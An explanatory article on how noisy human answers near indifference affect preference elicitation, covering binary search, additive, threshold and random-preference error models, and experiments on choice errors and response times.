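# Noisy human answers near indifference in preference elicitation

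## Indifference points, pairwise questions and binary search

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they value and how they trade one thing against another. Economists use it to measure how much less people care about money that arrives later. Health economists use it to put a value on a year lived with back pain. Designers of decision-support software use it to help someone choose among plans that each do well on some objectives and badly on others. All these fields commonly use pairwise questions, which offer two options and ask which one the person prefers.

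The elicitor, the person running the study, uses a series of such answers to infer a preference parameter, which is a number that summarises a trade-off, such as a discount rate or the weight someone gives one objective relative to another. The inference would be easy if people always picked the option they value more. They nearly always do when one option is much better, but when the two are almost equally good they hesitate, and some change their answer if asked the same question again.

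### Utility and the indifference point

Suppose an elicitor offers a person a choice between x pounds today and 100 pounds in a year, and can set x anywhere between 0 and 100. The person takes the money today at x = 95 and waits at x = 20. Their indifference point, the value of x at which they find both options equally good, is somewhere in between, say 70.

The elicitor needs a model to turn an indifference point into a preference parameter. *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) sets out the two usual models for delayed money. If A is the future amount, D the delay in years and k the discount rate, the present value is Ae<sup>−kD</sup> in the exponential model and A/(1 + kD) in the hyperbolic model. For someone indifferent between receiving 70 now and 100 in a year, the discount rate is about 36% a year in the exponential model and 43% in the hyperbolic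 one. In health, if someone finds ten years with back pain exactly as good as six years in full health, and the model counts every year equally, then a year with back pain is worth 0.6 of a healthy one.

The indifference point is based on the idea of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation. It describes a utility function as a way of representing preferences with numbers, where the option a person prefers gets the higher number and options between which they are indifferent get the same one. The numbers need not measure pleasure.

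An ordering alone puts few constraints on the utility numbers, though. If 50, 70 and 90 pounds today have utilities of 50, 70 and 90, the two steps between them are equal. Squaring the utilities preserves the order but changes the steps to 2,400 and 3,200. Measuring how much better one option is than another requires an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful. Theorists since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have usually built such scales from people's preferences between lotteries. For simplicity, the running example measures utility in pounds today. The delayed 100 pounds is then worth 70 to this person. The utility gap, which is the difference in value to them between the two options in a question, is the distance between x and 70.

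A question is a near tie when the utility gap between its two options is small relative to the noise in the person's answers. The same question can be a near tie for one person and easy for another, because their indifference points differ or because one of them answers more erratically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how small a gap can get with an old example of 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet someone who dislikes sweet coffee clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

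One could also define indifference by behaviour, as the value of x at which a person is equally likely to choose either option. This matches the definition by utility as long as noise pushes answers equally in both directions. If a person tends to take the immediate money when unsure, the fifty-fifty point would be somewhat below 70.

### Why elicitors ask for choices

A shortcut, called matching, is to ask the person directly what sum today would be as good as 100 pounds in a year. In a 2002 review that Hardisty and colleagues cite, 31% of discounting studies used matching and 52% used choices.

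The usual objection to matching is that people find it hard. In earlier work, Hardisty and colleagues had noticed that participants often struggled with the concept of indifference and with coming up with a number themselves. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that numbers are an unnatural way to express liking for a film, and that someone's score can change with their mood, while comparisons tend to stay more consistent over time.

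Attema and Brouwer (2012) tested this directly in *In search of a preferred preference elicitation method*. They asked students to trade length of life against health in two directions, once with the years in poor health fixed and once with the years in full health fixed. A consistent person should arrive at the same trade-off either way. When the students stated numbers, the two directions gave significantly different values at all three lengths of life tested. With choices instead of stated numbers, the discrepancy remained but was smaller at all three lengths, significantly so at two.

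In the second experiment by Hardisty and colleagues, discount rates from choices correlated at about 0.18 on average with 19 outcomes such as smoking, savings and credit-card debt, compared with about 0.10 for rates from matching. But matching was quicker, and its answers fitted the hyperbolic model better. The amounts offered also affected the discount rates that choices produced. When the future sums ran as high as 85,000 dollars, choices produced higher rates than matching, but in the second experiment, where the range was much narrower, they produced lower ones. Choices seem to predict what people do modestly better than matching, but each answer carries very little information.

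### Binary search without noise

A single choice shows only whether the offer is above or below the person's indifference point. To locate the point, the elicitor needs one offer below it and one above. Someone who prefers 10 dollars now to 11 in a year, but prefers 12 in a year to 10 now, must be indifferent somewhere between 11 and 12, and the elicitor conventionally records the midpoint, 11.50.

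Binary search, or bisection, is the standard way to shrink such a bracket quickly. The elicitor offers the midpoint of the current bracket. If the person takes the money today, the indifference point must be lower, so the midpoint becomes the new upper end. If they wait, it becomes the new lower end. Assuming for now that the person with an indifference point of 70 never makes a mistake, the first six questions go as follows.

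| Question | Offer today (x) | Answer | Range that remains | Distance of x from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | wait | 50 to 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 75 | take it | 50 to 75 | 5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | wait | 62.5 to 75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 68.75 | wait | 68.75 to 75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 71.875 | take it | 68.75 to 71.875 | 1.875 |
| 6 | 70.3125 | take it | 68.75 to 70.3125 | 0.3125 |

Each answer halves the range, so after n answers it is 100/2<sup>n</sup> pounds wide. Six answers leave a range of about 1.56 pounds, whose midpoint, 69.53, is 47 pence from the true value. Thirteen answers would guarantee an estimate within a penny.

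The offer in question n can be at most 100/2<sup>n</sup> pounds from the indifference point, because both lie inside a range that halves with each question. The actual distance, shown in the last column, can still rise from one question to the next, as it does from question 2 to question 3 and from question 4 to question 5. Three of the six questions in the binary search come within two pounds of the indifference point at 70, compared with five of the 99 in a plain list that offers every whole-pound sum from 1 to 99.

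Psychologists use this procedure more or less unchanged. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) offered participants a choice between 1,250 dollars now and 2,500 dollars in a year. A participant who chose to wait next saw 1,875 dollars now, and one who took that saw 1,563. These amounts are the same fractions of the delayed sum as 50, 75 and 62.5 in the example. Six choices narrowed the range to about 39 dollars, and the researchers treated the amount that a seventh question would have offered as the value of the delayed reward to that person.

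### Errors and inconsistent answers

If the person in the example accepts 68.75 pounds today, they give up something worth 70 pounds to them. This is an error, meaning an answer that picks the option with the lower underlying utility. Defining errors this way means assuming that the person has an underlying utility and that it doesn't change during the questions.

Designers of elicitation software often state this assumption explicitly. Zintgraf and colleagues, for example, suppose that users have true utilities that they cannot observe directly, and that they compare noisy versions of them. When a user contradicted an earlier answer, their software kept both answers as data.

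In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference in terms of choice, without reference to the mind. On that view, a person who takes the 68.75 prefers it, so the choice can't be an error. Economists have largely not followed Samuelson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a related doubt remains. People may construct their preferences when someone asks, in which case there was no indifference point at 70 before the questions began. Hardisty and colleagues found that the order and range of the options shifted people's discount rates, but that those rates still had some connection with how people lived. They conclude that time preferences are partly constructed and partly a stable trait.

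An elicitor can measure how stable a person's answers are, without assuming which answer is right, by asking the same question more than once and counting how often the answer changes. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In their larger study, 52 participants were asked six of the questions twice per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so choosing the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%, and the lowest possible score is 50%.

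Stability averaged above 99% on questions where nearly all participants agreed, and between 86% and 88% on questions that divided them. A question can divide a group without being close for any one member, so Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained, and used the weights to score the patients. On the divisive questions, participants were less stable when their weights gave the two patients closer scores, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of this correlation may be an artifact of estimating the weights from the same answers, because a participant who keeps switching between two patients will tend to get similar estimated scores for them.

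People can give inconsistent answers without making an error, for example if they change their minds between Monday and Thursday. They can also make the same error every time if the layout of the question misleads them. Repeating a question over two weeks can't distinguish noise from a change of mind or the effect of a mood.

Attema and Brouwer used a shorter interval, repeating some of their bisection questions at the end of the same run of choices. The session lasted about half an hour, so few people would have revised their views on health and length of life. Participants gave the same answer to a repeated second question 98% of the time, but to a repeated third question only 77.6% of the time. The researchers had expected a drop because the offer was likely to be closer to indifference by the third question.

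If we assume stable preferences, these figures convert into error rates. Two answers disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e) if each is independently wrong with probability e. Disagreement of 2% implies that about 1% of answers are errors, and disagreement of 22.4% implies about 13%. This calculation treats all participants as equally error-prone, which they surely are not.

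Binary search alone could not have revealed these inconsistencies, because every offer falls strictly inside the remaining range, so either answer is consistent with all the earlier ones. Someone who answered six questions by tossing a coin would get an indifference point that looked as exact as anyone else's. Wan and colleagues sensibly removed participants who failed attention checks, such as a choice between 150 dollars now and 75 dollars now, but a person can easily pass these checks and still guess when the offers are close.

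Binary search therefore needs the most precise answers where people answer least reliably. To narrow the indifference point to within a pound, the elicitor relies on the person to tell 70.31 pounds today from something worth 70 pounds to them, and a plain binary search never rechecks the reply. People would answer more reliably if the offers were far from their indifference point, but the elicitor learns little from those answers. For example, a person who takes 95 pounds today could be indifferent at any sum below 95.

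## Mathematical models of errors in pairwise answers

To allow for wrong answers, an elicitor has to make an assumption about how often they occur. An error curve gives the assumed probability of an error at each size of the utility gap, g. Psychologists plot the same relation as a psychometric function, often with the size of the offer on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that accept it on the vertical axis.

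The models differ in whether the randomness is in the reply, in the person's valuation of each option, or in the preference parameter itself.

### Constant error

Suppose a person always knows which option they prefer but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, because they misread the question or press the wrong button. The chance of an error is then 0.1 however large or small the utility gap between the two options, so the error curve is flat. Economists call such a slip a tremble, and psychologists call it a lapse.

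A constant error rate is reasonable when the two options differ greatly in value, but hard to believe close to a tie. It implies that the person in the running example would take 69.99 pounds today 10% of the time and 70.01 pounds 90% of the time. At exactly 70 pounds neither answer is wrong, so the elicitor has to add an assumption, usually that the person picks at random.

A constant error rate is convenient because repeating a question reduces error equally well however close the two options are to indifference. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three independent answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time, even when the options are a penny from indifference. Computer scientists call this model random classification noise, and *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes it as the easiest kind of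 noise for a learning algorithm.

### Noise in the utilities

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of how people make judgments, such as deciding which of two objects is heavier. Each time a person considers an object, their impression of it is its true value plus a random term, and they pick the object that makes the stronger impression. The same idea applied to preferences is additive utility noise. A person makes an error when the random terms favour the worse option by more than the difference in utility between the two options.

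Ge and colleagues write this in a general form. Let F(z) be the probability that the difference between the two random terms is below z. If the difference has a continuous, symmetric distribution, the error probability is F(−g). This probability is one half at a tie and slightly lower near a tie, and it approaches zero as the gap g grows.

Thurstone assumed that the terms were normally distributed. If the two are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation σ√2, and the error probability is Φ(−g/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Economists call this a probit model. Thurstone's general version also allowed the terms to be correlated. With correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), so errors become rarer when the same influences raise or lower both impressions together. Such shared influences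 seem plausible for similar options, such as two sums of money on the same day.

Hey, Morone and Schmidt (2009), in *Noise and bias in eliciting preferences*, model errors as normally distributed noise in money values. They assume that a person converts each gamble into the sure sum they would find equally good, and that the noise is measured in pounds. They estimated the noise in four methods of eliciting preferences, and it was generally lowest for pairwise choice.

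The main alternative to the normal distribution is the logistic. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, set out the usual derivation, in which each random term has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms with scale s has a logistic distribution with the same scale, so the error probability is

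1/(1 + e<sup>g/s</sup>).

Here s is the noise scale. The odds of a right answer are e<sup>g/s</sup>, so they multiply by about 2.7 each time the gap grows by s. The person errs 27% of the time at a gap of s, 12% at 2s, 5% at 3s and 0.7% at 5s.

Economists call this the logit model. Statisticians know it from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who gave each item a positive score and made the chance of choosing item i over item j equal to p<sub>i</sub>/(p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>). Setting each score to e<sup>u/s</sup>, where u is the item's utility, gives the logistic formula. The psychologist Duncan Luce extended the ratio rule to choices among more than two options in 1959.

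Suppose the person in the running example has logistic noise with s = 2.5 pounds. The six questions of the binary search had utility gaps of 20, 5, 7.5, 1.25, 1.875 and 0.3125 pounds, so their error probabilities are about 0.0003, 0.12, 0.05, 0.38, 0.32 and 0.47. Each figure assumes that the earlier answers were right, because an error changes the later offers. The chance of answering the first three questions correctly is about 84%. If those are correct, the chance of answering the last three correctly is only about 22%, so the chance of six correct answers is about 19%.

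Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one changes little near a tie. If the difference between the random terms is normal with a standard deviation of 4 pounds, the two curves have almost the same slope at the tie, and the last three error probabilities are again 0.38, 0.32 and 0.47. But the logistic distribution has heavier tails, so at a gap of 20 pounds its error probability is about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for the normal. Few studies include enough questions per person to measure either probability.

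### Threshold noise

With additive normal or logistic noise, a person can answer wrongly however large the utility gap between the two options. With threshold noise, the person can answer wrongly only when the gap is below a fixed bound, δ, much as a coffee drinker cannot taste one extra grain of sugar but can taste a spoonful.

One version puts no restriction on the answers inside the bound. The person might always take the money today when the options seem close, or always choose whatever is on the left. This version guarantees correct answers from δ upwards but specifies no error curve below it. Repeating a question may not help, because the person can give the same wrong answer every time. If δ is 5 pounds and someone answers every question as though their indifference point were 72 pounds, the true point could be almost anywhere between 67 and 77 pounds.

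The other version adds a random term to the difference in utility, drawn uniformly from between −δ and δ. An error occurs when this term is negative and larger in size than the gap, which has probability

(δ − g)/(2δ) for gaps below δ, and zero for larger gaps.

The error probability falls in a straight line from one half at a tie to zero at δ. With δ = 5 pounds, the curve starts with the same slope as the logistic curve with s = 2.5, and the last three questions of the search have error probabilities of 0.375, 0.31 and 0.47. These are almost the same as the logistic values, but the first three questions now have no chance of error. An elicitor with answers only from near the indifference point would struggle to tell normal, logistic and uniform noise apart.

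### Random preferences

In a random preference model, the preference parameter varies from one answer to the next. The person draws a new value each time and chooses without error according to that value. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, compares this to drawing from an urn with replacement. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden discussed such models in the 1990s, and others have since used them to estimate attitudes to risk and delay.

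Strictly, nobody makes an error in such a model, because each answer matches the person's preferences at that moment. To compare this model with the others, we can count an answer as an error if it differs from the answer the person's median parameter would give. The error probability is then the chance that the drawn indifference point and the median indifference point are on opposite sides of the offer.

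In the running example, this can give the same error curve as logistic noise in the utilities. Suppose the person's discount rate varies so that their indifference point has a logistic distribution with median 70 pounds and scale 2.5 pounds. They will wrongly refuse 75 pounds whenever they draw an indifference point above 75, which happens 12% of the time.

The models make different predictions when the stakes change. The same person might choose between 680 pounds today and 1,000 pounds in a year, which they value at 700 pounds today. With additive noise of 2.5 pounds, the 20-pound gap reduces the error probability to 0.0003. With random preferences, the variation in the discount rate moves the indifference point ten times as far in pounds as it did for 68 pounds against 100, so the error probability stays at 0.31. An elicitor could make the additive model match this by adding the assumption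 that the noise scale grows with the stakes.

### Adding lapses

Even people with precise preferences sometimes click the wrong button, so researchers often combine a constant error with one of the other models. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) reverse the intended answer with a small probability κ. If the original error probability is q, the new one is κ + (1 − 2κ)q. The new probability is still one half at a tie, but at large gaps it approaches κ instead of zero. Wilcox assumes that the person picks at random during a lapse, which gives the same formula with a lapse probability of 2κ, because half of the random picks are right.

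The table below compares the models, using a constant error of 0.1, a standard deviation of 4 pounds for normal noise in the difference, s = 2.5 pounds for logistic noise, δ = 5 pounds and κ = 0.02. The last column is for a choice between 70 and 71.25 pounds, both paid today.

| Model | Error probability at gap g | Very close to a tie | g = 1.25 | g = 5 | g = 20 | 70 or 71.25 today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
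| Constant error | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Normal noise | Φ(−g/4) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.0000003 | 0.38 |
| Logistic noise | 1/(1 + e<sup>g/s</sup>) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.38 |
| Threshold, unrestricted | anything below δ, then 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Threshold, uniform | (δ − g)/(2δ), then 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Random preferences | chance of drawing an indifference point on the wrong side | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0 |
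| Logistic noise with lapses | κ + (1 − 2κ)/(1 + e<sup>g/s</sup>) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

### Telling the models apart

The last column describes a dominated option, one that is worse whatever the person's discount rate. Additive noise implausibly implies that someone would choose 70 pounds over 71.25 pounds more than a third of the time. Random preferences imply that nobody would, because changing the discount rate never makes the smaller sum better. Wilcox notes that additive noise is known to predict too many choices of dominated gambles. But people do choose them occasionally, so Apesteguia and Ballester add a lapse to the random preference model. The additive noise model can be repaired with Thurstone's correlation between the two random terms, which should be close to 1 when the options are nearly identical.

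Asking the same question twice distinguishes constant error from noise that depends on the gap. With a constant error of 0.1, a person changes their answer 18% of the time, however close the options are. With logistic noise and s = 2.5, they change it less than 0.1% of the time at a gap of 20 pounds, 21% at 5 pounds and 47% at 1.25 pounds. Unrestricted threshold noise is compatible with no changes, since the errors could be the same each time.

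An average over many questions is much less informative. Chen and Liu cite a finding that people are about 75–85% consistent in choices between gambles. A constant error rate of 8–15% would produce that figure, but so would logistic noise on a mixture of easy questions and near ties. To distinguish these models, the elicitor needs to sort the repeated questions by utility gap, preferably using gaps estimated from other answers.

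Wilcox points to several experiments in which people changed a substantial share of their answers when the same questions were repeated only minutes later, so slow changes of mood can't explain all of the inconsistency.

Easy questions help distinguish lapses from logistic noise. In 100 questions with a gap of 20 pounds, logistic noise with s = 2.5 would produce 0.03 errors on average, while a lapse rate of 2% would produce two. An error at that gap has probability 0.0003 if s is 2.5 but 0.018 if s is 5, so if the model leaves out lapses, a single slip by a careful person can greatly inflate the estimated noise scale and raise the predicted error rate on every question.

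The amount of noise an elicitor attributes to lapses also depends on the rest of the model. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted two models with lapses, one with additive noise and one with random preferences, to the same 15,180 choices between sooner and later payments. The estimated chance of a reversed answer was 23% with additive noise and 6% with random preferences, although the estimated discount rates were nearly equal, at 27% and 26% a year.

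Lotteries can also help distinguish additive noise from random preferences. Suppose that instead of 75 pounds today or 100 pounds in a year, the elicitor offers a choice between a one-in-four chance of each. If the person values a one-in-four chance of something at a quarter of its utility, the gap in value between the options shrinks from 5 pounds to 1.25. Additive noise then raises the error probability from 0.12 to 0.38. Under random preferences it stays at 0.12, because at any given discount rate, a person who prefers one of the sums also prefers a one-in-four chance of it. An experimenter who overlooked noise could mistake the shift for a violation of expected utility theory, the theory that people rank gambles by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes.

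### Why choices can't separate utility from noise

In the additive models, the error probability depends only on the utility gap divided by the noise scale s. If we double all of a person's utilities and double s, every choice probability stays the same. Someone with strong preferences and a lot of noise can therefore have the same choice probabilities as someone with weak preferences and little noise, and we cannot tell them apart however many pairwise choices we collect.

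Researchers deal with this by fixing the units. Chen and Liu set the utility of receiving nothing to 0 and that of the largest prize to 1, and estimate the noise scale in those units. Wilcox describes an experiment with four prizes. The model has four utilities and one noise parameter, but the choices can identify only three numbers. John Hey and Chris Orme, who ran the experiment, set the lowest utility to 0 and the noise parameter to 1. Wilcox set the two lowest utilities to 0 and 1 and estimated the noise. Both conventions describe one person's choices equally well.

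The running example avoids the difficulty by measuring utility in pounds today, so s = 2.5 pounds has a concrete meaning. Utility over lotteries often has no natural unit, so an elicitor who assumes the same noise scale for everyone is making a claim about how one person's utility compares with another's.

### When greater risk aversion makes the safe choice less likely

In a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Apesteguia and Ballester showed how much trouble this can cause. Their example is a choice between 5 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 0.1 and 1 dollar otherwise. They use a standard utility function for an amount of money m, m<sup>1−ω</sup>/(1 − ω), where the preference parameter ω measures risk aversion. Someone with ω = 0 cares only about the average payoff. People with ω below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and people with higher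 ω prefer the 5 dollars.

With logistic noise on expected utility and s = 1, the probability of choosing the 5 dollars rises from 13% at ω = 0 to a peak of 78% at ω = 0.75, then falls back towards 50%, although one would expect a more risk-averse person to choose the 5 dollars more often. If an elicitor observes that someone takes the 5 dollars 72% of the time, ω = 0.4 and ω = 1.5 fit equally well. These values describe very different people, because someone with ω = 0.4 would swap the gamble for any sure sum above 3.35 dollars, while someone with ω = 1.5 would accept anything above 1.20 dollars.

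This happens because the utility function flattens as ω grows. At ω = 10, the utilities of all sums from 1 dollar upwards lie between −0.11 and 0, so the utility gap between the 5 dollars and the gamble is tiny compared with a noise scale of 1. A person with this ω values the gamble at only 1.01 dollars, but under the model they would choose it over 5 dollars almost half the time.

This result holds for additive noise in general. The chance of choosing the safe option keeps rising with ω only if the option's utility advantage also keeps rising. With this utility function, and with the other common one in economics, the advantage goes to zero as ω becomes very large. Because the advantage is positive at some values of ω, it must shrink over some range as ω increases. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank and where neither gamble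 dominates the other. Larger payoffs make the problem worse. If all the payoffs in the example grow by the same factor, the peak moves down from 0.75 towards 0.19.

They also measured the effect in data from 253 Danish adults who chose between gambles. The average ω was 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with random preferences. Among the most risk-averse fifth, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The additive model reached 1.46 only because its noise scale for this group was over 400 times smaller than for the whole sample, although the estimate was very imprecise. With the noise scale fixed at its whole-sample value, the estimate for the group was 0.71, compared with 1.92 for random preferences.

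### Remedies

Random preferences solve the problem because a person chooses the 5 dollars whenever they draw an ω above 0.19, and raising the centre of the distribution makes such a draw more likely. The same argument works for any pair of options that the parameter can rank. *Random discounted expected utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2024) extends the approach to people who differ in both risk and time preferences.

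Wilcox's contextual utility model still puts the noise in the utilities, but it divides the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes in the question. The motivation comes from perception experiments in which people confused the same tones more often when they heard them as part of a wider range. In the dollar example, the gap is 5% of the range at ω = 0.4 and 53% at ω = 1.5.

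One can also measure the gap in money, as Hey, Morone and Schmidt do. The table below gives the probability of choosing the 5 dollars under each approach. The noise is logistic throughout, with a scale of 1 for expected utility, 1 dollar for money values, 0.4 for the parameter ω and 0.2 for contextual utility.

| Risk aversion ω | Sure sum as good as the gamble | Noise on expected utility | Noise on money values | Random preferences | Contextual utility |
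|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.90 dollars | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 3.35 dollars | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 1.93 dollars | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 dollars | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.01 dollars | 0.52 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 0.99 |

All three remedies work here, but two can fail in other cases. Apesteguia and Ballester give a pair of gambles with five possible prizes for which contextual utility again makes the riskier gamble more likely to be chosen at ω = 0.9 than at 0.7. Noise on money values always works when one option is a sure sum, but can fail when both are risky, for instance if they have the same worst outcome.

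Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reply that the criticism "may have gone too far". They consider two gambles with the same worst outcome and the same average payoff, one of which has slightly more risk among its best outcomes. A moderately risk-averse person clearly prefers the safer one. An extremely risk-averse person looks almost entirely at the worst outcome, so the gambles are nearly equal to them and their answers can reasonably be noisy. Keffert and Schweizer conclude that the fault is in the question, which measures risk aversion poorly.

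Keffert and Schweizer propose measuring each option's shortfall as the sum of money that would make it as good as the best one, and adding the noise to that sum. They require greater risk aversion to make the safe choice more likely, but only for pairs where this sum changes steadily with risk aversion. These pairs include many of the gambles that experimenters use. I find this persuasive as a defence of noise that depends on the strength of a preference, but it doesn't justify adding noise to raw expected utility, and they don't claim that it does. They also found that noise on expected utility compressed people's estimated risk aversion into a narrow range when everyone had the same noise scale. Estimates were mostly in line with those of other models when the scale could vary from person to person. Letting the scale vary made little difference when the noise was on money values.

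### What this means for a search

Questions about money today against money later, like those in the running example, don't have this problem. A higher discount rate lowers the value of the later payment but not of today's money, so the chance of taking the money today always rises. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the problem can occur when both payments are in the future. When the choice is between an extra 5,000 dollars in five years and an extra 6,000 in ten, the chance of choosing the later payment starts to rise once the discount rate passes 19% a year. In the Danish study, where the earlier payment was only a month away, the discount rate would have had to be at least 425% for this to happen.

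A binary search over a sure sum of money is also safe. For any fixed ω, a larger sum has a higher utility, so the person is more likely to accept it. They also choose the option they prefer more than half the time, so the majority answer will be correct if the question is repeated enough times.

A search over ω can go wrong if it interprets the answers using noise on expected utility. Suppose an algorithm starts with equal probabilities for ω = 0.75 and ω = 10, and the person takes the 5 dollars ten times in a row. For each answer, the algorithm multiplies the first probability by 0.78 and the second by 0.52, so after ten answers it treats ω = 0.75 as about 50 times more likely. Yet a person with ω = 10 values the gamble at only 1.01 dollars and would be expected to take the 5 dollars every time. With random preferences or noise on money values, the same ten answers would favour ω = 10.

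## Experimental evidence on errors and response times near a tie

Most of the models above imply that errors become more common as the utility gap shrinks. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published an early test with real money in 1951.

### One gamble at ten prices

*Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the results for one of Mosteller and Nogee's participants. The participant could accept or refuse a gamble with a 1/3 chance of losing 5 cents and a 2/3 chance of winning X cents. X ranged from 7 to 16 cents, and the participant saw each version 14 times.

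Someone with a fixed indifference point and no errors would have refused every offer below that point and accepted every offer above it. This participant refused the gamble all 14 times at 7 cents and accepted it all 14 times at 16 cents. In between, the acceptance rate rose gradually, and from 9 to 12 cents they sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same offer. Mosteller and Nogee estimated that the participant would have accepted half the time at 10.6 cents. At that offer, the gamble gains 5.4 cents on average, so this person wanted a lot of compensation for the risk.

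A constant error rate can't produce this pattern, because acceptance would then stay at one low level below the indifference point and one high level above it. Fourteen offers per version are too few to show how rare errors become far from the indifference point. Someone with a 10% chance of accepting each offer would still refuse all 14 about 23% of the time. Mosteller and Nogee also chose this participant as an illustration, so the curve may be tidier than most.

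### The circularity problem

The curve above relates acceptance to a sum of money, which the experimenters knew. To combine results from different gambles or different people, researchers need utility gaps, which they have to estimate from choices. They usually fit a model such as logit, which assumes that errors become rarer as the gap grows, and choose the utilities that make the choices fit this assumption as closely as possible. If they then plot the same choices against the fitted gaps, they will tend to see a smooth S-shaped curve whether or not people behave that way.

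Mosteller and Nogee recognised a version of this problem. They had built their utility scale from the points at which participants accepted half the time, which guaranteed a 50% acceptance rate at a utility gap of zero.

One solution is to estimate a person's utilities from one set of choices and test the pattern on another. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) do this for choices between lotteries in *Noise and Bias*, and two of them had already done it in a betting experiment published in 2022. In each of 170 rounds, 93 students saw one red card and two black cards, and decided whether to pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would beat the red one. For example, if the red card was an 8 and the black cards were a 2 and a 4, two of the eight black cards left in the deck would win, so a prize of 40 cents would make the bet fair. The prizes ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the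 fair amount, so whether to bet depended on the person's attitude to risk.

The researchers used each student's odd-numbered rounds to estimate their risk aversion and calculate the utility gaps in the even-numbered rounds, and vice versa. To show what would have happened without this split, they replaced all the students' answers with simulated coin tosses. They got a neat S-shaped curve when they fitted utilities to all the tosses and plotted the same tosses against the fitted gaps, but the curve disappeared when they split the rounds.

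The pattern held in the students' real answers after the split. Students made errors about half the time when the estimated utility gap was close to zero and almost never when it was very large. Their error rates averaged 27% and ranged from 10% to 44%. Decisions took about two seconds on average, and the slowest were those with the smallest utility gaps. Differences in average winnings, which ignore attitudes to risk, predicted errors less well and had no clear relation to response times.

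Splitting the data doesn't remove every artifact. If the researchers slightly misjudge a student's risk aversion, they will put the indifference point in the wrong place. Any choice on an offer between the estimated and true points will then look like an error, even if the student never makes one. These false errors also cluster near an estimated gap of zero, so they would exaggerate the pattern. The response times are harder to explain this way, because a mistake in the estimate wouldn't make students hesitate.

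### Judging the longer of two lines

Another solution is to pay people according to a property of their choice that the experimenter can measure. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, asked 119 people to choose the longer of two lines, 120 times each. Participants could view only one line at a time, but could switch between them as often as they liked, with no time limit. They earned more for choosing longer lines, so choosing the shorter one was always an error.

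The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for 24 of the 60 pairs, with 238 answers per pair. The last column gives the values of a logistic error curve with a noise scale of 6.5 pixels, for comparison with the 240-pixel lines.

| Difference in pixels | Longer line 160 pixels | Longer line 240 pixels | Longer line 320 pixels | Logistic curve, s = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
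| 3 | 33.6 | 36.1 | 45.0 | 38.7 |
| 5 | 23.9 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| 15 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

The error rate falls smoothly from about one half to almost zero, and the logistic curve follows the 240-pixel results closely. Lapses must have been rare, since only one of the 476 answers was wrong when the lines differed by 40 pixels and the longer one was 160 or 240 pixels.

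No single noise scale in pixels fits all three columns, though. A difference of 15 pixels produced 4.2% errors when the longer line was 160 pixels but 16% when it was 320 pixels. Errors seem to depend on the difference as a share of the length, a regularity psychologists call Weber's law. They were about equally common for 5 pixels in 160 and 10 in 320 (24% and 22%), for 10 in 160 and 20 in 320 (10.5% and 9.2%), and for 15 in 160 and 30 in 320 (4.2% for both). Duffy and Smith's models also fitted better when they used the logarithm of length, which makes errors depend on the ratio between the lines. This experiment doesn't show whether people judge money in a similar way, but if they do, someone with a noise scale of 2.5 pounds around 70 pounds would have one of about 25 pounds around 700 pounds.

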